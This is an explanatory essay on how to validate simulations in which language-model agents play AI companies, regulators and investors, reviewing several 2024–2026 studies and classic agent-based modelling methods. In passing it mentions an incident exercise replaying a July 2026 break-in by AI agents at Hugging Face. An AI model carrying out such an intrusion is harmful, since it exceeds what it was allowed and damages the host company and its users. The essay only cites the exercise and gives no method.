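# Validating Simulations with Language-Model Agents for AI Governance

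## What these simulations are and what it means to validate them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Researchers who study AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer how companies and states develop AI) now use LLMs to simulate the people and organisations involved. One model plays an AI company that must divide its budget between research and safety, another plays a regulator, and another plays an investor. A program passes the effects of each model's choices to the other models over many simulated months, and the researchers study the final state of the market or policy.

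An LLM agent is a large language model prompted to play an actor, such as a company or regulator, with a program that turns its replies into actions. A generative agent-based model is a simulation in which LLM agents make some or all of the decisions, and its target system is the part of the real world that its designers want to represent. The transcripts often read well, but that is not evidence that real companies or regulators would act the same way. Validating a simulation means finding out whether it resembles its target system closely enough for a stated purpose.

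### One simulated turn

The simplest kind of simulation can be written out in half a page. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prompt for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The prompt begins with a persona prompt, which describes the role the model is to play: "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff." It then lists the payoffs (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), leaves a slot for the history of play, and requests an answer in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. The answer must contain an action, either "Cooperate" or "Defect", and a short reason. A program then looks up the points, adds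 the round to the history and writes the next prompt.

Governance simulations run the same loop with much more in it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six fictional AI companies that compete on public benchmarks. The paper includes its prompts, so readers can follow one month of the simulation from start to finish.

The program first writes the state of the world into a message for each company. The fixed part of the message tells the model to act as the company's strategy team and gives a short profile of the company. The profile is based on a real laboratory's public image but uses an invented name, so that the real firm's reputation does not affect the model's decisions. The program rewrites the rest of the message each month to include the latest scores, rivals' announcements, the company's own recent accidents, its market share and budget, and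 the memos that the same agent wrote in the previous two months. It includes the memos because an LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent has no record of earlier months except what is in the message.

The agent replies in JSON. It picks one of five settings, from "much_more" to "much_less", for research, safety, product and each benchmark it might prioritise. It also writes a new memo and up to 250 words of reasoning. If the reply does not fit the format, the program sends the same prompt again, and after three failed attempts it carries over the previous month's budget. When a company's budget stays the same, the cause may therefore be formatting errors rather than a decision by the agent.

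The adjudicator is the person, rulebook or language model that determines what each player's action brings about. Dave and colleagues use fixed rules. A company's chance of an accident in a given month starts at 20%, and the program multiplies it by several factors, one of which is 1 − 1.5 × (the safety share of the budget). Under this formula, which the designers chose, an agent that raises its company's safety share from 15% to 30% lowers the factor from 0.775 to 0.55 and the chance of an accident by about 29%, other things equal.

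The program then publishes new scores, draws accidents at random and moves customers between companies. A regulator agent picks one of seven options, from no action to an emergency investigation, and investor agents allocate money. The next month's messages include the new state of the world. Forty such months make one run, which is a complete play of the simulation from start to finish. A run should normally count as one observation in a statistical analysis, rather than forty, because the decisions inside it depend on one another.

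Fixed rules only work when the designers can list the possible moves in advance. Where players may propose anything, the adjudicator has to use judgement. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which an LLM receives every player's plan and an instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative". The designers found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to bring in events that no player had planned. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a mixed arrangement in which the player states an action and its odds of success, the adjudicator converts the odds into a target number, and the roll of a twenty-sided die determines whether the action succeeds.

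### Two older practices, and why AI governance wants them

The loop comes from agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individuals who follow rules and interact, and the modeller observes what they produce together. The usual example is a flock of starlings, which has no leader. A program can reproduce the flock by modelling how each bird responds to its neighbours. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, date the method's use in social science to Thomas Schelling's work on segregation in the early 1970s. For most of the method's history, agents followed short "if-then" rules, and many social scientists doubted that people behave that way. LLM agents follow prompts instead. This answers the complaint that agents are too crude, but Larooij and Törnberg think it may worsen the older complaint about evidence, because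 nobody can trace why an LLM gave a particular reply and the same prompt can produce different replies.

The adjudicator comes from wargaming. A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a conflict or crisis and face the consequences. Its subject need not be military, and Hogan and Brennen include disaster response and technology problems. Epstein traces the adjudicator's role back to Kriegsspiel, the war game of the 1820s, in which tables and dice determined what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow, and both methods are still used. Hogan and Brennen concede that a wargame without human players is, strictly, only a simulated wargame. On their automated system, a tabletop exercise that takes a small group twenty minutes or more runs in under a minute, so an analyst can run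 it many times and see how the endings vary.

People working on AI governance have clear reasons to want such simulations. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) notes that before a government enacts a rule on AI, analysts have to anticipate whether it will pass, whom it will affect and who will gain or lose. There are few past cases to learn from. The actors are strategic, so a rule changes the behaviour it was written to address. Dave and colleagues point out that formal game theory becomes intractable once the actors differ, know different things and affect one another through many channels. And once a policy is enacted, no one can observe how the same year would have gone without it. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) notes that agent-based modellers have long worked where experiments are difficult or unethical, which is also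 the case in AI policy.

The questions with the least precedent most need a simulation, but its agents also have the least basis for answering them. Larooij and Törnberg warn that LLMs can become erratic in situations far from anything in their training text, and a world with several rival builders of very powerful AI is such a situation.

At least four kinds are in use:

- Strategic games. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, have LLM agents play companies that choose each round between slow, safe development and fast, risky development, and Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, apply game-theoretic agents to regulation.
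- Market simulations, such as the one that Dave and colleagues built.
- Policy forecasts, in which Le and colleagues ask LLM actors whether a policy will pass and whom it will help or harm.
- Incident exercises, such as Epstein's, which replays the aftermath of a July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

Verification means checking that the program does what its designers specified. Validation means checking that the simulation represents its target system well enough for a stated purpose. Calibration means adjusting a model's settings until its output fits known data. Robustness is how well a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the simulation's design or wording.

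The two-company race of Pham and colleagues is small enough to show the difference. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 unit and an unsafe round by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, but it may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The probability of the setback is

q = p × (unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds),

where p is a maximum risk that the designers set. With p at 0.6, a winner that played unsafe in three rounds out of six faces a 30% chance of losing everything. Suppose a programmer divides by nine, the average length of a race, when this race lasted six rounds. The program then uses 20%, runs without an error message and produces sensible-looking results. It has failed verification, and nothing in the transcripts would give that away.

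A simulation whose code is correct can still be valid for one question and invalid for another. In this game, only a winner can suffer the setback, and a company that finishes behind keeps its round-by-round earnings however recklessly it developed. That is a fair simplification for studying how players trade speed against risk, as Pham and colleagues do. It would be a serious flaw for a policymaker who wants to know which companies are likely to cause accidents, since a real company in second place can have an accident too.

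Calibration would not fix this. A designer could adjust p until the LLM agents chose the unsafe option as often as human players did in some experiment, but the agents might still make that choice differently, for instance by ignoring the rival's last move where the humans had copied it. Agreement with the experiment's data would also no longer test the model, because the designer had used that data to tune it.

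One could test robustness by renaming the two options "A" and "B" or by reordering the rules. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, call these representation-level changes, because they change only how the game is presented to the model. Design-level changes, their other category, alter the set-up itself, such as which LLM plays or who interacts with whom. They argue that researchers have worried almost entirely about realism and neglected robustness. The neglect is real, but a robust result can still depend on unrealistic rules. A simulated race may produce the same result under fifty wordings, but its rules still exempt every loser from accidents.

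### Sargent's framework

The standard map of these checks predates LLM agents. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, starts from the system under study and distinguishes two things that modellers make from it. The conceptual model is their description, in words, diagrams or equations, of who acts, what they can do and what follows. The computerised model is that description as a running program. Four checks cover the ground between them:

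- Conceptual model validation: are the theories and assumptions sound, and is the representation reasonable for the purpose? A race with two companies and no governments fails here for a question about export controls, before anyone has written code.
- Verification: does the program implement the conceptual model correctly?
- Operational validation: is the output accurate enough for the purpose, across all the conditions in which people intend to use the model?
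- Data validity: are the data for building, testing and running the model adequate and correct? Dave and colleagues rate each of their structural assumptions as calibrated, anchored or stipulated, which lets a reader see which ones rest on outside evidence and which ones the designers simply chose.

The modeller has to repeat the checks after any change to the simulation model. This is a heavy demand for LLM simulations, because switching to a newer version of the language model replaces the decision-making of every agent at once.

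LLM agents also fit awkwardly into the scheme. An LLM agent's decision rule is a prompt plus billions of numerical parameters that no one wrote by hand, so a colleague can't check it line by line as they could a traditional agent's code. If the agent miscounts its own progress in the race, the simulation no longer matches its designers' description, even though the code has no bug. Pham and colleagues therefore add a check of "task validity", which tests whether the agent can recall the rules, reconstruct the current state and work out the final result. Good individual agents don't guarantee a valid simulation, however. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) objects that researchers often treat a whole simulation as validated once they have shown that its agents behave believably, even though they want to learn about the collective result.

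Sargent ties validity to a model's purpose. The modeller should set the acceptable range of accuracy before building the model, or very early on, and a model meant to answer several questions has to be validated separately for each. Ye and colleagues add that stronger claims need more evidence, with exploring an idea needing the least, explaining a mechanism needing more, and advising on policy needing the most. A model that fails one test is invalid, but however many tests it passes, it might still fail under conditions that weren't tested. Sargent calls the probability of accepting an invalid model the "model user's risk" and wants it kept small. For costly or dangerous decisions, he thinks it can be useful to have validity judged by a third party independent of both the developers and the sponsor.

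The part of the framework that creates the most difficulty for AI governance is Sargent's distinction between observable systems, whose behaviour one can collect data on, and non-observable ones. Dave and colleagues accept that their system is non-observable, since nobody can watch the real AI industry under rules it never had. For such cases, Sargent advises exploring the model's behaviour as thoroughly as possible, varying its settings, consulting experts and comparing it with other valid models, and he says that very high confidence is usually out of reach. Dave and colleagues therefore hold their model only to the direction and ranking of effects and make no claim about size. They also acknowledge that agreement between their LLM-driven and rule-driven versions does not test the scoring, because both versions use the same scoring code.

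### The parts that can fail

Any of five parts of a simulation can produce a misleading result. It makes sense to check them roughly in the order they enter a turn, because an early fault makes the evidence about every later part unreliable.

1. The agents may lose track of the rules or the score. They may also follow the rules perfectly and still decide unlike the people and organisations they stand for.
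2. The wording of the prompt may drive the choices, so that a table in place of a paragraph, or one language model in place of another, changes the conclusion.
3. The scenario rules, including the goals, payoffs and starting values, may already contain the answer. The accident formula above guarantees that safety spending pays off in fewer accidents, whatever the agents do.
4. The adjudicator may favour certain actions, or rule differently on the same action when asked twice.
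5. The outcomes may disagree with real events or with games that people have played, or may measure something other than what the claim is about.

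## What the simulation is used for and how much evidence each use needs

How much a fault in one of these parts matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. In an invented example set in the simulated market of Dave and colleagues, the regulator agent opens an emergency investigation into one company after an accident, and all six companies raise their safety budgets over the next few months. One researcher notes that an investigation may also influence the company's rivals, and looks for real cases. Another explains the result by saying that the rivals read about the investigation in their monthly messages and wanted to avoid one themselves. A third tells a government that giving its regulator this power will raise safety spending across the industry.

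All three work from the same transcripts. If the result came from an oddly worded persona prompt, the researcher looking for real cases wastes some time searching the archives, but the government may pass a law that has no effect.

### Three levels of claim

Ye and colleagues give these uses names and match each to a standard of evidence:

- An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis or illustrates something that could happen. The researcher should show that the result does not hang on one prompt, one model or one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws).
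- A mechanism claim gives the reason why a collective outcome comes about. The researcher has to vary how the agents are specified, what they remember, who interacts with whom, how the environment works and how the outcome is measured. In the invented case, she could delete the news of the investigation from the rivals' messages. If their budgets rise anyway, her explanation is wrong.
- A policy or intervention claim says what a measure would achieve. It needs the most demanding checks, because readers may take a simulated effect for a reliable prediction about the real world.

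Using a simulation to identify a mechanism requires more evidence than using it as a probe. Ye and colleagues describe a simulated social network in which like-minded clusters form in every run, but many agents end up in different clusters from one run to the next. The process that produces the clusters may therefore vary between runs, so seeing the pattern recur is not enough to identify its cause. They also ask for stronger checks when a simulation is more open-ended or covers a high-stakes subject, such as public health or policy making.

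All of this concerns robustness. Ye and colleagues add in an appendix that extending a result to human behaviour also requires external validation, meaning a comparison with evidence from outside the simulation. Their levels are therefore best read as a minimum.

Agent-based modellers sorted their work by purpose long before LLM agents existed, and their lists are longer than the one here: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exploration, illustration, analogy, and helping a group of people reach a shared understanding. An exploratory probe roughly corresponds to illustration and theoretical exploration. A mechanism claim is an explanation, at least of what happens inside the model. A policy claim is a prediction of what will follow if the government takes a particular action.

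A model can serve one of these older purposes without serving another. Harbour pilots used tide tables for centuries before anyone could explain the tides. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't give the date of the next one, an example that Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, takes from the modeller Joshua Epstein. Explaining what happens in a simulation therefore doesn't show that it can predict, and more of the same checks won't show it either. The test of prediction is whether the model's output matches data that the modeller did not have when building the model. A good fit to data already in hand is much weaker evidence, as with calibration.

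### A game of users, developers and regulators

Buscemi and colleagues built a game small enough to check by hand. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI product, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. An LLM agent plays each role and doesn't see the others' choices before making its own. All three agents in a game run on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large.

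A user who adopts a safe product gains 4 points, while one who adopts an unsafe product gets 0.8 or −0.4, depending on a risk setting. A developer earns 4 if the user adopts, minus 0.5 for making the product safe, or minus 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it breaking the rules. The regulator also earns 4 when the user adopts. It loses 0.5 for enforcement in one version of the game and 5 in the other. It loses another 0.5 for punishing a violator but receives a bonus, which the researchers varied.

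When users trust without conditions, a regulator has little reason to be strict. If the developer complies, enforcement only lowers the regulator's payoff. If the developer breaks the rules, a strict regulator in the cheap version earns 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 plus the bonus, while a lenient one earns 4. Strictness therefore earns more only if the bonus exceeds 1 in the cheap version or 5.5 in the expensive version.

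Under conditional trust, the user knows the regulator's reputation and adopts only if the regulator enforces the rules, so a lenient regulator earns nothing. When enforcement is cheap, a strict regulator facing a compliant developer earns 3.5, and the developer earns more by complying (3.5) than by being caught (2.5). When enforcement is expensive, a strict regulator earns −1 and would do better by being lenient. On the payoffs alone, conditional trust should therefore produce safe AI when enforcement is cheap but not when it is expensive.

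In single-round games, GPT-4o's agents leaned towards trust, compliance and enforcement under conditional trust at both prices. Mistral Large's agents settled on no trust, unsafe development and lenient regulation at both prices. Each model's results matched the theory at only one price, and the two models' results departed from it in opposite directions.

Buscemi and colleagues then gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or an aggressive developer, in the cheap version with conditional trust. The two models' results now mostly matched, showing distrust and defection. Buscemi and colleagues take this as a sign that fixing the personality makes results easier to repeat. However, in most of the combinations they tried, one added line of description was also enough to overturn GPT-4o's earlier result.

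Buscemi and colleagues draw conclusions at every level. They write that the results "provide guidance for AI regulation systems", and they advise authorities to show that they are dependable and to keep the cost of regulation manageable. The advice is sensible, but the game adds little support for it. The main experiments use two models and one prompt template, with no comparison to what any regulator has done. Each agent also represents the average of a population, and they acknowledge that real companies might move abroad to escape a strict regime or turn compliance into a selling point.

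The evidence supports, at most, a modest claim about mechanism inside the game: when enforcement costs little, a larger bonus for catching violators leads LLM regulators to enforce more often. A similar effect appeared with both models, in single rounds for GPT-4o and over ten rounds for Mistral Large. The evidence supports no mechanism claim about conditional trust, the more interesting question, because its effect in single rounds changes direction with the model. The paper's warning to game theorists that the choice of model profoundly affects the results is better supported than its advice to regulators.

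### Ranking policy options with rewritten stories

The second case sounds closer to a policy claim. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to help policymakers choose among the many proposed measures against harms from AI. They studied three harms that generative AI could do through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested measures against each harm, including 31 against political manipulation. A government could adopt any combination of those 31, so there are 2³¹ possible packages, or about 2.1 billion.

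Here the language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, does the adjudicator's job on its own, and no LLM agent plays a company or a regulator. The model starts with a story of about 340 words, set in the United States in 2029, in which the harm takes place, and rewrites it as if a given package of measures had become law. It then rates both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude (how many people the harm affects). The drop in the ratings counts as the harm that the package prevents.

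Each package gets a score:

score = α × (harm prevented) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

Harm prevented is the average over three stories, with severity weighted at 0.65 and magnitude at 0.35. The cost figures come from the four researchers themselves, who rated how expensive each measure would be and could rule it out as legally or technically unworkable. Public support comes from earlier surveys. The three quantities are put on a common scale and weighted by α, β and γ, which a policymaker can choose. Barnett and colleagues searched the packages with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random packages, combines parts of the high-scoring ones, makes a few random changes and repeats. It finds good packages but can miss the best one.

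Averaged over the three harms, the results were these:

| Emphasis | Weights (harm, cost, support) | Measures chosen | Drop in severity | Drop in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| Support ignored | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Cost ignored | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
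| Mostly support | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

The weights affect which measures are chosen. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs selected at least one measure that the researchers had judged unworkable, such as making social media companies label every AI-generated post, even though nobody can reliably detect such posts. Barnett and colleagues present this as a reason to keep experts in the process, which seems right.

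The harm column is harder to interpret. A single measure lowers severity by 1.28 points, and eleven measures lower it by 1.76. The first measure may produce most of the reduction, or a language model may write a milder story whenever it is told that a law exists, whatever the law is. Rewriting the stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on parking, would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting alone.

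To check the rating step, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 US residents to rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. With so few stories, the true figure for magnitude could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.88, even if the stories are treated as independent. In an older set of 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, the raters barely agreed with one another (a reliability score of 0.07, where 0 means no agreement). The model can still track the average rating when people disagree, but it did worse on the stories where they disagreed most. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, also tested as raters, gave lower scores overall, but the drops did not differ significantly.

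There is reasonable evidence that the model can guess how harmful an average reader will find a story, but the design does not test whether the law would have the effect that the story describes. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction, call the work a proof of concept, and want policymakers to treat its output as a starting point. The strongest claim the study supports is that certain policy packages make a story seem less harmful once a language model has written them into it. This is an exploratory probe, even though every item in it is a policy, because the level depends on the claim being made rather than the subject matter.

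### People, organisations and AI systems

The same output can also stand for different parts of the world, and each calls for a different comparison.

When a simulation is meant to represent individual people, the natural test is to ask people and agents the same questions. Chen describes a study that built agents from life-story interviews with 1,000 individuals and checked whether each agent could predict its interviewee's survey answers. The story ratings in Barnett and colleagues' work are another example. Barnett and colleagues note that language models capture averages and general norms better than the behaviour of particular groups, especially marginalised ones, so a model may pass this test for a population and fail it for the people a policy affects most.

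An agent that resembles a typical person may still simulate a company poorly, because a company's decision to delay a product, for example, comes out of budgets, lawyers, investors and arguments between departments. Evidence for simulated organisations has to come from what real organisations have done, or from exercises in which experienced people play them as a group. The framework of Ye and colleagues excludes agents that stand for states and other aggregate actors. Its levels of claim still make sense for simulated companies and regulators, but applying them there extends the framework, and its advice on which design choices to vary may not cover the internal workings of a firm.

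The remaining target is AI systems themselves. Companies and governments may use language models to draft rules, advise officials or negotiate, and Buscemi and colleagues ask how such systems would respond if developers used them to help write governance guidelines. For that question, the model in the experiment is an example of what is being studied, so GPT-4o does not need to decide like a human regulator.

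The meaning of some results depends on whether the simulation is used to study people or AI systems. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's choices reflect what it absorbed in training about the EU's AI Act and public distrust of AI companies. For a researcher studying human regulators, that influence is contamination, because the agent may be repeating commentary instead of responding to incentives. For a researcher studying AI advisers, it is part of the finding, since a deployed adviser would have the same training. Buscemi and colleagues use both readings. They infer from the agents' distrust that regulators have a poor reputation in the training data, and then advise real regulators to earn the public's trust. They describe the inference as a hypothesis, and if it is correct, it is about the models, whereas the advice is about people.

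Even when a simulation is used to study language models themselves, the model tested has to represent the models the claim covers. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were on the market at the same time and gave opposite answers on conditional trust, so neither could represent the other, let alone later models with different training. The test conditions matter too. An AI adviser in a ministry would have documents, tools and a supervisor, and would write memos, whereas the agents in the game picked one of two options from a payoff description. A fair claim about AI advisers would name the model, the version and the conditions, and a developer would have to repeat the test on each new model. This is tedious but possible, because a researcher can test the system an official is about to use, whereas she can't test next year's AI industry.

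### A simulation that planners used

Most of these studies end when the paper is published, but Li, Das and Shirado (2025) developed their simulation with an institution. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes their work with a university's emergency-preparedness team, mainly with five of its staff, from May 2024 to August 2025. They took the simulation through five rounds of design, guided by the staff's feedback.

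The first simulation was about misinformation. A hundred LLM agents, playing students, received a lockdown announcement and passed it on through a small social network. The planners thought the subject was important but the simulation was of little use, because they couldn't check it against real conversations, many of which take place in private channels during an emergency. So the researchers and planners chose to simulate something they could observe, the crowd leaving the annual graduation ceremony.

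The next version had 500 agents in a simplified stadium, and the planners immediately pointed out that it lacked aisles and bottlenecks, disabled attendees, volunteer coordinators, and the real wording of announcements. Li and colleagues think this reaction was valuable in itself, because the planners had not mentioned several of these details in interviews and noticed them only when they saw a simulation without them. In a version with these details and 3,000 agents, the planners saw that crowds heading for distant exits collided well before reaching them. They used recordings of the simulation to train coordinators for the May 2025 ceremony.

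Then the researchers attended the ceremony. More than half of the people there were family and friends, and congestion was worst where students went to find their relatives, whom the simulation had left out. The final version included families and had nearly 13,000 agents. A language model, GPT-4.1, chose each agent's destination and what it said, while ordinary rules moved the agents around without collisions. The planners judged that the simulation's routine exit, which took about 20 minutes, matched what they saw every year.

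The researchers and planners then used this version to compare responses to an emergency by measuring how long it took 80% of the agents to leave. Moving the coordinators made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23% in the severe-weather scenario, and it also helped in a bomb threat unless the bomb was near that exit. One planner suggested a gate behind the stage instead, but the team dropped the idea after the researchers tested it and found it slower than the north-west exit.

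The planners wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency and revised the guidance for coordinators to have them direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one place. The new exit, the proposal with the 23% figure, was the only one they did not adopt straight away, and it went to a formal feasibility review. This suggests that the planners used the simulation more to think through procedures than to get numbers.

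This is the most convincing case of practical use among these studies, but it has two weak points that matter elsewhere. The first is that Li and colleagues added the families after watching the ceremony, then compared the result with the same kind of ceremony, so the match is partly a fit to known data. Comparing the simulation with the next year's crowd would be a better test. The second is that planners who had come to trust the simulation for a routine exit went on to trust it for a bomb threat. Li and colleagues call this bootstrapping trust, and people come to rely on most tools this way, but realism in a routine exit may not carry over to a panic. The emergency scenarios remain untested under Sargent's rule that each purpose needs its own validation. Li and colleagues say they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer.

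They think this kind of work is likely to be useful when the situation is routine, recurring and observable, the users have the power to change the decisions involved, and they can discuss the outcomes in operational terms. In their view, managing hospital beds and train disruptions meets these conditions, but long-term climate adaptation, national security strategy and the governance of online misinformation often do not.

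AI governance looks much more like the second group. Competition between AI companies does not repeat every year, so a team cannot observe it, simulate it and check the simulation against the next round. Decisions are also spread over legislatures, agencies, firms and foreign governments. Even on the campus, the planners found that a bomb threat gave the police authority and limited what the planners could change. A question about whether a licensing rule makes AI development safer has no obvious measure comparable to "eighty per cent of people out of the stadium". Some narrower tasks are closer to the first group. An agency that receives reports of AI incidents could hold a drill every year, time how long a report takes to reach someone who can act, change who calls whom, and compare a simulation with the next drill. That would validate a simulation of the reporting chain, but it would not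 show how companies behave when a rival pulls ahead.

### Exploration or prediction

If the conditions for prediction are so rare in this field, one response is to stop trying to predict. Chen argues that people who use LLM simulations for policy have picked up the wrong habit from chatbots, that of asking a question and getting an answer. In Chen's view, they describe a scenario, read the story that comes back and judge whether it is believable. They rarely change a setting, run a batch of simulations and see where the result flips, as users of older agent-based models routinely did.

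Chen's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. It showed that neighbourhoods can become sharply divided even when residents only mildly prefer neighbours of the same kind, and it let users find the level of preference at which this stopped happening. The model was valuable for these uses, not for forecasting a particular city. Chen connects this to a distinction that Steve Bankes drew in 1993 between consolidative and exploratory modelling. Consolidative modellers gather established knowledge into a single model and use it as a substitute for the real system, while exploratory modellers treat many models as plausible and look at how the conclusions change from one to another. Chen thinks only exploratory modelling is realistic for policy problems, where people disagree even about what the problem is. Modellers then treat differences between runs as information about what might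 happen, instead of averaging them away as noise.

This view has considerable merit. It fits how the campus planners worked and what Barnett and colleagues recommend when they invite policymakers to try different weights. But Chen's evidence that the question-and-answer habit is harmful is indirect. It comes from research on people who used chatbots and reasoned less deeply even when the answers were accurate, and Chen reports no experiment with users of simulations. Chen also concedes that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as real insight.

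That risk is considerable with LLM agents. Schelling's users knew what they had changed when they moved a slider. Ye and colleagues found that the layout of a prompt's text can change the outcome, so someone who rewrites a persona prompt may mistake a layout effect for a discovery about companies. A difference between runs is informative only if what varied corresponds to something in the world. Exploration therefore needs robustness checks as much as prediction does. The campus project supports this, since the simulation's match with a routine exit gave the planners enough trust to explore hypothetical emergencies.

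Others would allow LLM simulations only for generating hypotheses. Ye and colleagues raise this objection to their own position: the agents are not human, so their output cannot be evidence about humans, however robust it is. They reply that evidence comes in degrees, and that a claim which holds across many changes of wording, design and model deserves more weight than one which does not, even if it is still weaker than evidence from people. They also note that researchers already use such simulations to test public-health and platform policies.

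On the other side, a 2025 position paper by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues calls LLM social simulations "a promising research method" in its title. Optimists can also point to work, mentioned by Barnett and colleagues, in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did. Barnett and colleagues also cite the Anthis paper for one of the method's weaknesses, the difficulty of generalising.

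Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the simulation is meant to represent. Success at predicting how people respond in experiments supports using LLM agents as stand-ins for people in similar experiments, but gives little support for using them to simulate a company's board. The objection that the agents are not human is strong when the claims are about people and organisations, but doesn't apply to claims about AI advisers. For simulated people and organisations, the objectors seem right that robustness alone is not enough, and researchers' existing use of the method for policy is not evidence that it works. Such a simulation could do more than suggest hypotheses if it were successfully compared with something outside it, but nobody has yet made such a comparison for most questions about AI competition.

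A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses can still do harm. With all weights equal, the method of Barnett and colleagues reduces 31 proposals against political manipulation to one or two, and a busy official may look into only those. If the language model happens to write more vivid stories about transparency than about auditing, auditing drops off the list, and nobody will commission the study that could correct the mistake.

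## Lessons from earlier agent-based models

Agent-based modellers struggled to get their results accepted long before LLM agents existed. According to Larooij and Törnberg, the method grew quickly in the 1990s but stalled after 2010, when journals increasingly asked for calibration and validation against real data and many modellers could not supply them. Critics complained that the agents' rules came from the modeller's intuition, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Most of these problems also apply to LLM agents, and so do the remedies, although several remedies have become harder to carry out.

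### One pattern, two explanations

Equifinality means that different rules can produce the same pattern. A model that reproduces a pattern is therefore one possible explanation of it, and other explanations may fit equally well.

In an invented example, one large AI company spends 20% of its budget on safety every year, and four smaller companies watch it. The smaller ones spend 12% in the first year, then 16%, 18% and 19%. One modeller thinks they copy the leader, because customers compare them with it. In her model, each small company moves halfway every year towards a target:

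target = 10 + 0.5 × (leader's share)

A second modeller thinks the small companies free-ride. The more the leader spends on keeping the industry's reputation clean, the less they feel they need to spend:

target = 30 − 0.5 × (leader's share)

When the leader spends 20%, both targets are 20%, so both models reproduce the data exactly. The government then considers a law that would make the leader spend 40%.

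| | Copying | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies, years 1 to 4 | 12, 16, 18, 19 | 12, 16, 18, 19 |
| Small companies after the law, once settled | 30 | 10 |
| Average of all five companies | 32 | 16 |

Under the first model the law raises average safety spending by more than half, and under the second it pushes the average below where it started. The data cannot separate the two because the leader's share never moved. In fact, every rule of the form

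target = 20 + k × (leader's share − 20)

fits perfectly, whatever the value of k. More years of the same data would not help.

### Looking for more patterns

Ecologists, who used agent-based models widely before social scientists did, developed a way to choose among rival rules for the agents. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a general strategy for designing and testing such models. The modeller collects several patterns from the target system, preferably at different levels (single agents, groups, the whole system), and writes down the rival rules. She then runs a version of the model with each rule and drops the versions that miss any of the patterns. Even crude patterns can be useful, because a rule that reproduces one by luck is less likely to reproduce five.

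In the example, suppose the records show that the leader once cut its safety share to 16% for a year, when the small companies were at 19%. The small companies' share would then fall to 18.5% under the copying model and rise to 20.5% under the free-riding model, so the direction of the change alone is enough to reject one of the two. However, the method can only test rules that someone has proposed, and a young industry with a handful of large companies provides few patterns to test them against.

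A modeller can also set part of the data aside, build the model on the rest, and then check it against the held-out part. For this to be a real test, the held-out part has to contain something new. In the example, the year of the leader's cut would have worked, but the fourth year would not, because both models would have predicted 19% and passed.

### Varying everything at once

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the output moves. Modellers often change one input at a time, which can mislead when inputs interact. In the example, the law might be poorly enforced, so that the leader ends up at some level L below 40%. The average of the five companies then settles at

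20 + (L − 20) × (1 + 4k) ÷ 5

The effect of L on the average depends on k. With k at 0.5, every ten-point increase in L raises the average by six points, and with k at −0.5 it lowers the average by two. A modeller who fixes k at −0.25 and varies only L finds that the average stays at 20%, and may conclude that enforcement doesn't matter. A global sensitivity analysis detects the interaction because it varies all the uncertain inputs together across their plausible ranges. Modellers often summarise the result with Sobol indices, which give the share of the variation in the output that comes from each input or combination of inputs. In the example, the government would also learn from the analysis that it should find out how small companies respond to the leader before it legislates.

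### Docking two models

An independent team can also rebuild a model, or check whether a different model gives the same results. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) called this comparison docking, after spacecraft docking.

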